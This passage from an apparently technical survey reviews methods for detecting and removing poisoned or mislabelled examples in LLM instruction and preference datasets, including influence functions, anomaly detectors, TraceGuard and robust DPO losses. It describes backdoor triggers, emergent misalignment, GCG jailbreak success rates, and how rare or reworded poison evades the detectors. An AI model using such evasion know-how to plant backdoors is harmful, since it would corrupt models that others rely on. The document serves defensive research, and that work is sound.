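Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully written examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the combined data. The top 20 percent of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 percent of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44 percent for LESS and an expected 20 percent for random selection. f-INE also did better than LESS when the target was abortion, and its scores varied 64 percent less across three training runs.

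One poisoned answer, a story about Biden's childhood that ends on a doubtful note, received a score of 2.64 from f-INE and 0.04 from LESS. Its gradient matched the test questions strongly at a few checkpoints and hardly at all at the others, so the average that LESS uses was close to zero. Catching such cases requires storing gradients from 100 checkpoints.

For screening, 60 percent recall in the top fifth is still modest. Poison made up nearly 5 percent of the dataset, and roughly one in seven flagged examples would be poisoned. About 20 of the 50 poisoned instructions would remain.

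### Unsafe examples in large datasets

A validation set can also consist of outputs the model should never produce. The screener then looks for training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradients of those outputs, because training on such examples would make the outputs more likely. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) see this as an alternative to moderation classifiers, which can recognize only the kinds of harm their developers listed in advance.

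The later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, reduces how much neutral words in the training and target texts contribute to the comparison. Most words in an unsafe text are harmless, and they can make it look similar to a safe one. For example, instructions for making a weapon and instructions for making bread both contain "then add" and "wait until". The method improved attribution for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and for gender bias, and outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers.

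In the largest application so far, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, October 2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They left out the Hessian, used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.

The first test involved emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers the misaligned model later gave. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. None of the code examples mentions the later harms, so a content filter would have found little. But the test needs a model that is already misaligned, and the gap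 between the two scores makes it hard to predict how well it would work on a third model.

The Tulu 3 test is closer to screening before training. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches automatically for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

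| Success rate of the attack | Qwen | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| 20% removed by an LLM judge | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37% | 30% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also kept most of the models' other abilities, but nobody knows which of the 188,000 removed examples did harm. Many were simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems, or solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues speculate that training on very direct answers teaches models a habit of complying immediately, but they have not tested this.

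Model activations may be a better signal than gradients for tracing harm back to training examples. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied a 7-billion-parameter model that began to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO training. Goodfire trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to find the responsible preference pairs. Removing those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 percent, more than gradient-based or LLM-judge filtering did, at a tenth of the cost once the probe was ready. Swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent, which suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled.

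### When nobody knows the trigger

All these results depend on test cases that show the harm, and a hidden backdoor affects the output only when the trigger is present. Suppose the two-weight reward model had a third weight that mattered only for prompts containing the trigger. For a validation pair without the trigger, the gradient for that weight is zero. If the Hessian doesn't link the third weight to the others, poison that acts only through it has an influence of exactly zero on that pair, however much damage it does. A language model's weights separate less cleanly, but the poison could still rank among thousands of harmless examples.

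The published tests largely avoid this problem. Li describes the method as needing no knowledge of the attack, but the single-transformation run used the 100 test samples with the most trigger words. Panda and colleagues used ten test questions about the same target as the poison. These results apply to a screener who already suspects the right target, or to an investigator who has seen the model misbehave and can use the bad outputs as test cases.

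A screener who doesn't suspect a particular target can test many possible ones. Once the training gradients are stored, a new validation set needs only its own gradients and some dot products, so checking 200 companies, politicians and causes is practical. Reviewing the results is harder, because each check produces a ranked list whether or not there is any poison, and 200 lists of 100 examples could mean reading 20,000 examples. A list deserves attention if its top examples share a contributor or an odd phrase.

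Self-influence measures how much training on an example affects the loss on that same example, so it needs no validation set. Panda and colleagues used it to find mislabelled digits, because a model can fit a wrong label only by learning from that example. Self-influence is less suited to finding poisoned examples that all pair the same trigger with the same response. If there are 250 of them, removing one hardly changes the loss on it, because the model learns the same response from the other 249.

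## Testing, comparing and combining detectors

Published detection rates are measured on other datasets, usually with errors the researchers planted. The dataset being screened may have quite different topics, answer lengths and labelling habits, so whoever is screening it can run the same kind of test on it. This means verifying that a small set of examples is clean, planting known errors in it, running the detector on the whole dataset, and then having people read samples of what it flagged and what it passed.

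### Planting errors

Testers should verify the labels before flipping any, because flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it, and a good detector would then be penalised for not flagging that pair. At least two people should judge each example independently, without seeing the recorded label. Pairs on which they disagree are worth keeping as a separate group, because a test that uses only easy pairs overstates the detector's accuracy.

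The size of the clean set depends on how low a false positive rate it must confirm. If a detector flags none of $n$ clean examples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. If 0.5 percent of the data is poisoned, the false positive rate must be about 0.4 percent for half the flags to be correct, and confirming that takes at least 750 clean examples. Measuring recall takes fewer examples. With 200 planted errors and a recall of 80 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 points.

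The easiest errors to plant are random flips among the verified pairs. Clear-cut flips, which affect only pairs on which every checker agreed, set a minimum standard. A detector that misses most of them is probably set up incorrectly.

Biased flips imitate annotators who share a habit. Min and colleagues marked the longer answer as chosen in 20 percent of their training pairs. Only about a third of those labels changed, since the other pairs already favoured the longer answer. The same method works for a preference for bullet points or a confident tone. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses a related method on 19 classification datasets. Several simple labelling rules vote on each example, and errors arise where the rules conflict or don't apply. The paper describes such errors as closer to real ones than random flips are.

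Disagreements between annotators are another source of realistic errors. If one of three annotators dissented on a pair, the screener can replace the majority label with the dissenting one. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, added errors of human origin to existing crowdsourced datasets and found them harder to detect than synthetic ones.

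A test for poison needs a trigger with a harmless effect. For example, the answer could end with a remark about the weather whenever a prompt mentions an invented town. Planting 50, 100 and 250 such examples in separate runs covers the range in which simple backdoors start to work. One version should repeat the same remark and another should vary it, because a test that uses only repeated remarks may measure only whether the detector can find repeated text. The altered answers should also be no longer than the clean ones, since GradSentry's results may depend heavily on length. A group of 100 sound examples on one obscure subject makes a useful decoy. If the detector flags the decoy as readily as the trigger, it is responding to rarity.

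The screener should run the detector at the settings planned for real use and plant only one kind of error per run, because a large batch of planted flips would weaken the trial model for the other tests. If the settings need tuning, the screener can tune them on half of the planted errors and measure performance on the other half. One run should have no planted errors, since methods such as GraCeFul always remove something. The screener should also record every planted example so that all of them can be removed before the final training run.

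### Why planted errors are easier to find

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared 25 detector variants on image and tabular data, all of which use a trial classifier's predictions. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were errors, and the researchers counted the errors it missed. The most consistent variant averages the classifier's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels.

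On CIFAR-10, this variant missed 7.2 percent of the errors when 20 percent of labels were wrong at random, and 5.7 percent when half were. With labels from human annotators, it missed 23.4 percent of the errors when 9 percent of labels were wrong, and 12.6 percent when 40 percent were. Rare errors are harder to pick out with so few flags, which explains part of the higher miss rate at 9 percent. But 40 percent lies between the two random error rates, and the variant still missed about twice as large a share of the human errors.

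In preference data, random flips fall on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, while people mostly make mistakes on close ones. The score that Cho and colleagues tested did worse than guessing when they flipped 10 percent of labels, all on hard pairs. Natural errors can also come from biases that the detector shares, such as a preference for long answers. Planted poison has a further weakness as a test, because the person who designs the trigger usually knows how the detector works and may unconsciously choose a trigger it can find.

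### What an audit can show

An audit measures how well a detector finds the errors already in the dataset. Readers judge samples of flagged and unflagged examples, mixed together so that they don't know which is which. Suppose a detector flags 6,000 of 50,000 preference pairs, and readers find wrong labels in 180 of 300 flagged pairs and 15 of 300 unflagged ones. Across the full dataset, that works out to about 3,600 errors among the flagged pairs and 2,200 among the rest, so recall is about 62 percent.

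Most of the uncertainty comes from the 15 errors found in the sample of unflagged pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged pairs is about 3 to 8 percent, so the detector may have missed between about 1,350 and 3,550 errors, and recall may be between 50 and 73 percent. Reading only the flagged pairs would have given the precision, 60 percent, but no estimate of recall.

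Auditing the unflagged examples works poorly for poison because poison is so rare. If a fraction $p$ of the examples is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest share still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Random examples read, no poison found | Poison could still be | In a dataset of 50,000 |
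|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | about 500 |
| 600 | 0.5% | about 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |

A dataset could therefore still contain several times the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, even if a sample of 300 is clean. The limits also assume that readers recognise poison when they see it. If they notice only half of it, up to 2 percent of the dataset could be poisoned despite 300 clean examples. If each poisoned answer looks correct, as in Clarke and colleagues' number lists, reading examples one at a time provides no evidence that the dataset is clean.

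Reading flagged examples is usually more useful than reading random ones. With 0.5 percent poison, 300 random examples contain 1.5 poisoned ones on average and have a 22 percent chance of containing none. If a detector has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, 300 of its flagged examples contain about 22 poisoned ones. Finding none among them would be strong evidence that the dataset does not contain 250 poisoned examples of a kind the detector can catch. The test with the harmless trigger shows which kinds it can catch.

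### Comparisons on the same data

No study appears to have run all five families of methods on the same instruction or preference data and reported recall and false positives for each. The closest is a test by Min and colleagues, in which influence beat confidence scores, distance scores and two LLM judges. The distance scores lost even though the researchers tried all 32 layers of the model and kept the one with the best AUC. But influence used validation pairs chosen to expose the bias, which the confidence score did not use.

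In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) compared three anomaly detectors and an LLM judge on poisoned instructions. Their attacker contributes maths questions with solutions, along with requests for a question on some topic, each answered with one of the attacker's own questions. Training on these requests makes a model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. The test data had 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones, and the anomaly detectors flagged the most suspicious 2 percent.

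CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like, gave the best result. It caught 39 percent of the poison with 37 percent precision when given only the answers, but none when given only the prompts. It perhaps did better on the answers because a question stands out among worked solutions. The LLM judge, which checked qualities such as relevance, safety and privacy, caught 4 percent of the poison and flagged nearly 5 percent of the benign examples, so it did no better than chance.

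Another detector, DATE, has a reported recall of 40 percent on the prompts and a precision of 2 percent. These figures may be better than chance, although they also look like chance, because the researchers removed duplicate prompts first. The figures would fit if only five distinct poisoned prompts remained and DATE flagged two of them, which would be 20 times better than random selection. Removing duplicates would also have destroyed the most obvious clue, the roughly 20 copies of each poisoned prompt.

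Other studies compare methods within one family. Luo and colleagues ran four trial-model methods on the same simulated clear-cut flips. All four caught between 94 and 99 percent of the flips, but their false positive rates differed much more. The rate was 0.4 percent for a regression that discards the worst-fitting pairs and 0.8 percent for RW-DPO, the team's own method. The two methods with the highest recall had far higher false positive rates, at 15 percent for PLC-DPO and 35 percent for a method that fits a separate correction to each pair.

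In text classification, Chong and colleagues found that sorting held-out examples by the loss of a fine-tuned language model beat more complex methods. Pickler and colleagues found that cross-validation is often unnecessary if the score averages over all epochs, including those before memorization. With one such score, a single run missed 23.9 percent of the human errors in CIFAR-10 at the 9 percent error rate, compared with 25.7 percent for cross-validation. No variant was best on every dataset. A clustering method missed the fewest errors in a set of fetal heart-rate records but missed about 33 percent of the human errors in CIFAR-10 at both error rates.

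The broader comparisons by Yeh and Li and Reddy and colleagues tested only the models trained afterwards, not detection.

### The five families side by side

The table collects the evidence for each family of detectors. It shows what each family has achieved but not which is best, because the results come from different tests.

| Family | What it catches | What it needs | Cost | Reported detection |
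|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | Clear mistakes that the judges don't share | Outside LLM judges or reward models | HH-RLHF: about $350 for one LLM judge, or six hours on four GPUs for six reward models | One judge: 4% of poison at a 2% poison rate. No measured recall for committees on preference labels |
| Cross-source checks | Errors that the second source doesn't share | Trusted human labels, or a reference model that has not seen the data | In Skywork's example budget, 50 cents per human label and 1 cent per further pair | About 78% of wrong labels at an error rate of 41%, with 5% false positives (estimated from Skywork's audit) |
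| Fit of a trial model | Scattered, clear-cut errors | A training run on the suspect data | Little beyond that run | 31% of random flips at a flip rate of 20%, with 11% false positives |
| Anomaly detection | Repeated triggers, phrases and topics | Word counts, embeddings or gradients | From almost nothing for word counts to 20–50 milliseconds per example for gradients | CVDD: 39% at 2% poison, with 1.3% false positives. GraCeFul: 87–100% at 10% poison, with none |
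| Influence functions | Examples that promote a harm the test cases show | A trial model and at least 50 or so suitable test cases | 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, or one hour on eight GPUs for 939,343 examples without the Hessian | 80% of length-biased flips at a rate of 6.6%, with 34% false positives |

A method's results depend on what the researchers planted in the data. GraCeFul's test attached the same invitation to every poisoned answer, while Furukawa and Oprea's attack used ordinary maths questions. Some researchers chose the cut-off to match the known number of errors, which a screener can't do because they don't know that number. Other papers report only an AUC, which isn't enough to calculate precision because precision depends on the cut-off.

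Enrichment, or precision divided by the share $\pi$ of bad examples, allows for some of these differences. It equals recall divided by the share of the dataset that the detector flags. But it can't exceed $1/\pi$. A perfect detector has an enrichment of 2.4 if 41 percent of labels are wrong, and 200 if 0.5 percent of examples are poisoned.

Recall divided by the false positive rate has no such ceiling. This ratio, $R/F$, is the factor by which a flag raises the odds that an example is bad:

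$$\text{odds after a flag} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}.$$

The next table gives both measures where the published figures allow it. The f-INE and LESS rows use Panda and colleagues' test, which contains poisoned instructions about Joe Biden.

| Method and test | Share bad | Enrichment | Highest possible | $R/F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's second stage, natural errors | about 41% | 2.2 | 2.4 | about 16 |
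| RW-DPO, random flips, language model | 20% | 2.0 | 5 | 2.7 |
| RW-DPO, clear-cut flips, simulation | 5–10% | about 12 | about 13 | about 120 |
| GraCeFul, answers with an added link | 10% | 10 | 10 | no false alarms |
| Influence, length bias | 6.6% | 2.2 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Influence, sycophancy bias | 4.2% | 1.5 | 24 | 1.6 |
| f-INE, top 20% of the ranking | 4.8% | 3.0 | 21 | 3.3 |
| LESS, top 20% of the ranking | 4.8% | 2.2 | 21 | 2.3 |
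| CVDD on answers | 1.9% | 19 | 52 | about 30 |
| LLM judge on the same data | 1.9% | 0.9 | 52 | 0.9 |

A flag from Skywork's filter is much stronger evidence than a flag from influence on length bias, although the two methods have the same enrichment. Enrichment is low for Skywork's filter only because so many of the labels were wrong. f-INE and LESS each flag a fifth of the data, so their enrichment cannot exceed 5, which is a tighter limit than the table shows.

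The ratio $R/F$ can also be used to roughly forecast what share of a detector's flags will be correct on another dataset. If CVDD kept its ratio of 30 on data with 0.5 percent poison, about 13 percent of its flags would be correct. The forecast fails if the errors in the new dataset are easier or harder to find, so a test on errors planted in the screener's own data should take precedence over any published ratio.

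### Combining two detectors

Two detectors can be more useful than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, so $R/F$ is 16, and they screen 50,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned. If their errors are independent, requiring both to flag an example multiplies the ratios, giving 256. This turns odds of 1 to 199 into about 1.3 to 1, or a precision of 56 percent. Accepting a flag from either catches nearly all the poisoned examples but produces many more false alarms.

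The two detectors' decisions must be independent among the poisoned examples and, separately, among the good ones. The last two rows of the table instead assume that their decisions have a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

| Rule | Poison caught | Good examples flagged | Precision | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 200 (80%) | about 2,490 | 7% | 50 |
| Both, independent | 160 (64%) | about 124 | 56% | 90 |
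| Either, independent | 240 (96%) | about 4,850 | 5% | 10 |
| Both, correlated | 180 (72%) | about 1,310 | 12% | 70 |
| Either, correlated | 220 (88%) | about 3,670 | 6% | 30 |

Correlation between detectors does the most harm to the rule that requires both to flag an example. The rule's recall rises slightly, but shared false alarms cut its precision from 56 to 12 percent. An embedding method and a gradient method, for example, are likely to share false alarms because both tend to flag rare topics. Pairing either of them with a check of the answer's accuracy might reduce the overlap.

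The planted test can measure the correlation between detectors. If two detectors each miss 20 percent of 200 planted errors, both should miss about 8 of them if their misses are independent, and about 24 if the correlation is 0.5. Similarly, both should flag two or three of 1,000 clean examples if their false alarms are independent, and about 26 with a correlation of 0.5.

Requiring both flags can save computation, because the detector that needs more computation has to score only the examples the other one flagged, about 2,690 here. But it leaves 90 poisoned examples in the data, enough for some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Requiring both flags also makes sense only when the detectors find the same kind of error. A trial model finds scattered flips and a word count finds repeated triggers, so almost no example would get both flags. Those two detectors should each have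 their own cut-off, and the screener should accept a flag from either.

Detectors can agree on few records, and their agreement can be weak evidence of an error. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) ran three detectors of label errors on about 870,000 app records. At default settings they flagged 392,954 records between them but agreed on only 7,598. Three detectors that flagged the same combined total at random would agree on up to about 5,200. Reversing the labels that all three flagged didn't improve the trained model.

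### TraceGuard and the problem of shared misses

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combine detectors in a more elaborate way in *TraceGuard*, which deals with images paired with text. They reason that poisoned examples must reinforce one another to change a model, and that this should leave traces across the dataset even if each example looks normal. They compute six scores with fixed public encoders, without training a model on the suspect data. One measures whether examples with similar images also have similar texts. Another measures how often a phrase recurs across the dataset, and a third measures whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit better with the texts of similar images.

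Different scores catch different attacks. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the neighbour disagreement score caught 90 percent of the poisoned examples in the Shadowcast attack but only 9 percent in the Text-Guided Backdoor attack. The phrase frequency score caught 2 percent of them in Shadowcast and all of them in Text-Guided Backdoor.

Averaging the rankings would hide a signal that appears in only one score. Suppose a poisoned example ranks above 99 percent of the dataset on one score and exactly in the middle on the other five. Its average rank is the 58th percentile. If the scores are independent, about a quarter of clean examples will have a higher average.

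TraceGuard instead forms five rankings from the six scores and counts how many rankings place each example in their top 10 percent. It chooses the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts, then looks for the cut-off that best separates those examples from the rest. If many of the selected examples share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, it can also select other examples with that phrase, even below the cut-off. The amount removed therefore varies with the dataset, and the screener doesn't need to know the poison rate.

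Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of clean ones. Of the three rival filters, the one with the highest recall uses pretrained models to check whether image and text are consistent. It removed 46.9 percent of the poisoned examples and 23.0 percent of the clean ones. In another test on five attacks, averaging the six rankings and removing the same number of examples left attack success rates between 24 and 100 percent. With TraceGuard's own selection, no rate exceeded 3.2 percent.

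Combining scores can't help when they all miss the same poison. TraceGuard caught all the poison from one attack, BadCLIP++, in the main test but missed it at all four tested rates below 5 percent. TraceGuard's six scores use the same encoders and rely on patterns that recur across examples, so they may all weaken when poison becomes rare. An attacker who knows the method can also make the scores miss the same poison. When Li and colleagues spread the Text-Guided Backdoor over two alternative wordings, recall fell to 13 percent.

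High recall was not always enough to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the poison in ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded about 94 percent of the time. In a separate run, removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.6 percent. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10 percent of the examples in clean single-source datasets and 20 percent of those in a clean mixed-source dataset. Fine-tuning datasets usually mix sources too. TraceGuard might work on prompts and answers instead of images and texts, but the published tests all used data with images.

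## Removing, relabelling or down-weighting what is flagged

After a detector flags an example, the screener can remove it, flip its preference label, rewrite its answer, ask a person to decide, or keep it but give it less weight in training. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the example, which a suspicion score alone doesn't show.

| Fault | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A good and a bad answer with the labels swapped | Flip the label | The corrected pair teaches the right preference |
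| Two harmful or useless answers, or a prompt too vague to answer | Remove | Either label rewards a bad answer |
| Two answers of nearly equal quality | Reduce the weight | The label carries little information |
| A useful prompt with a wrong answer | Rewrite the answer | Removal would lose the prompt too |
| A planted trigger or behaviour | Remove the whole group, including unflagged examples with the same trigger or contributor | A few dozen leftovers may be enough for a backdoor |
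| A rare topic, dialect or opinion | Ask someone who knows it | Detectors often mistake rarity for error |

Swapping the chosen and rejected labels can backfire on poisoned data. If an attacker has planted praise for Tesla in the chosen answer, the swap trains the model to avoid Tesla when the trigger appears. Down-weighting is risky too. If reducing the weight of examples had the same effect as reducing their number, 250 poisoned examples at a fifth of the normal weight would act like 50, which was enough for some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A screener who has found the trigger could also write normal answers to some prompts that contain it, to counter any poison still in the data.

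Human review is affordable when few examples are flagged. At 50 cents per label, the rate in Skywork's example budget, checking 2,690 flagged examples would cost about $1,350.

### Removal and flipping in PrefCleanBench

In their benchmark of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li compared removing flagged preference pairs with flipping their labels, using five of the detectors on four datasets. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 of them, while flipping did so in only 3. The table shows the results for the committee of six reward models.

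| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Yeh and Li attribute the difference to the variety of faults in preference data. Their earlier work found at least six causes of unreliable data, and flipping fixes only one, where the wrong answer is labelled as preferred. They found that many of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs had poor prompts, which had led to generic or invented answers. Flipping can't fix those prompts, and it adds errors where the labels were right.

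Wrong flips probably did extra harm because the benchmark fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers before DPO. The model therefore learns first to imitate a wrongly promoted answer and then to prefer it.

The gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, 8.48 against 3.18, may overstate the harm from flipping labels, since unanimous removal scored about as low there as both kinds of flipping, even though it flips no labels. Two other reward models also scored the majority-flipped model below the uncleaned one. But when GPT-4o compared the same two models, the flipped one won or tied 55 percent of the time.

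### When flipping is safe

Flipping worked much better for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where people agreed with 92 percent of the flipped labels. With human guidance, adding the flipped pairs raised the reward model's score at all nine stages of the comparison, but without that guidance, adding them lowered the score at seven of the nine. In the final models, the flipped pairs raised the average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

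Part of the difference from PrefCleanBench is that Skywork trained reward models, which can learn from the correct order of two bad answers without having to generate one. The accuracy of the flags also matters, because flipping the flagged labels reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flags are correct.

Removal leaves less data, so the screener has to weigh quantity against quality. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses training on $n$ pairs of which a random share $e$ have flipped labels. For the loss it proposes and a simple class of models, the trained model's error is at most proportional to $1/\big((1-2e)\sqrt{n}\big)$. Therefore $(1-2e)\sqrt n$ can serve as a rough measure of how much signal a dataset contains. The table applies this measure to the earlier example of 50,000 pairs, 10,000 of them mislabelled, and six voters who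 flag by majority.

| Voters' errors | Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Signal (no cleaning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Remove | 40,200 | 4.2% | 1.37 |
| Independent | Flip | 50,000 | 6.4% | 1.45 |
| Correlation 0.4 | Remove | 35,600 | 7.3% | 1.20 |
| Correlation 0.4 | Flip | 50,000 | 19.1% | 1.03 |

When the voters are independent, 85 percent of the flags are correct, and flipping the flagged labels gives slightly more signal than removing the flagged examples, even though it leaves more errors. When the voters are correlated, only 52 percent of the flags are correct, and flipping has almost no benefit.

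The same measure gives a rule of thumb that a small batch of flipped pairs adds signal if its value of $1-2e$ is more than half that of the remaining data. If 5 percent of the remaining labels are wrong, at least about 73 percent of the flips must be right. Skywork's flips easily pass this test. People endorsed only 57 and 61 percent of the flips by its two older reward models, so those flips would do slight harm or make no difference.

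The rule assumes that wrong flips are random. If a judge favours long answers, its wrong flips all teach the model to favour them too, so the screener should read a sample of flips and check whether the chosen answers have become longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cautions that the team did not fully verify the flipped pool, which may contain preferences that few people share.

### How much to remove

Yeh and Li tested removing 10 to 40 percent of the pairs with two methods that only rank them, the reward gap and the IFD gap. The table shows the average reward.

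| Dataset and method | No removal | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward gap | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| HH-RLHF, IFD gap | 6.00 | 6.06 | 5.78 | 5.82 | 5.80 |
| UltraFeedback, reward gap | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| UltraFeedback, IFD gap | 4.11 | 4.17 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, IFD gap | 6.32 | 7.11 | 6.32 | 6.93 | 6.72 |
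| HelpSteer2, reward gap | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |
| HelpSteer2, IFD gap | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.56 | 6.75 | 6.71 |

They conclude that the best proportion to remove is between 20 and 30 percent, which matches the estimated noise in HH-RLHF. The table gives this little support. Only 15 of the 32 removals raised the reward, and 10 percent was the best proportion in four of the eight rows. On UltraFeedback, reward-gap removal lowered the reward at every level, and the drop grew as more data was removed. GPT-4o's comparisons fit the conclusion somewhat better, since the win-or-tie rate was highest at 20 or 30 percent in five of the eight rows.

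A weak detector would produce such mixed results. Suppose 20 percent of labels are wrong and the detector has an AUC of 0.73, about what Cho and colleagues measured for randomly flipped labels. If the scores for correct and wrong labels are both normally distributed with equal spread, removal has the following effects.

| Removed | Wrong labels left | Good pairs lost | Change in signal |
|---|---|---|---|
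| 10% | 16.6% | 6% | +6% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 14% | +6% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 24% | +4% |
| 40% | 11.0% | 33% | +1% |

Removing between 10 and 20 percent of the pairs works best, but the gain is so small that variation between training runs could hide it. Removing as many pairs as there are errors is therefore not a reliable rule. It is safer to audit successive slices of the ranking and stop when most of the flagged labels are correct.

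### Robust losses

A robust loss keeps every pair and allows for errors in the training objective. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with margin $m$. The robust loss is

$$\hat\ell_\varepsilon(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

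Suppose that the margin is $m$ when the label is correct. The model then sees $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_\varepsilon(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_\varepsilon(-m) = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

The two $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$, so on average the noisy labels give the same loss as clean ones. But the estimate is noisier. By the error bound above, matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many pairs when 20 percent of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40 percent are.

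The correction works only on average and doesn't identify wrong labels. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, it adds the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every pair's gradient weight. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), subtracts $\varepsilon$ instead, so training stops widening a pair's margin once the model gives the label probability $1-\varepsilon$.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability vary between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates each pair's probability from the answers' lengths, perplexity and reward margins. A pair has no effect on training if the estimate is 50 percent, and its effect reverses if the estimate is higher. The table compares the effect of a single pair under each method when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

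| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| −2 (model disagrees) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −5 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

Only FA-DPO largely ignores a label that the model strongly contradicts. This protects it from clear flips but also makes it harder for a correct label to correct the model when it is wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment (2025)* proves that under Dr. DPO, another robust loss, a flipped label also keeps some influence even when the model contradicts it extremely strongly.

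Luo and colleagues also compared several losses in their language-model test with randomly flipped labels. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the answers of a model trained with each loss to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Ties count as half, so 50 percent means the two models did equally well.

| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
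| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

In this test, RW-DPO only reduced the weight of the pairs it flagged. At most half of its flags were correct, which is too few to justify flipping their labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped and unflipped pairs alike. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so their advantage may come partly from something other than finding flips, such as less overfitting during the second pass through the data.

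PLC-DPO also handles near-ties separately. Cho and colleagues argue that keeping such a pair at full weight teaches a preference that isn't there, and flipping its label teaches the opposite preference. They add a loss of $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, weighted by how likely the pair is to be a tie, which pulls the margin $m$ towards zero. In their own tests, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5 percent.

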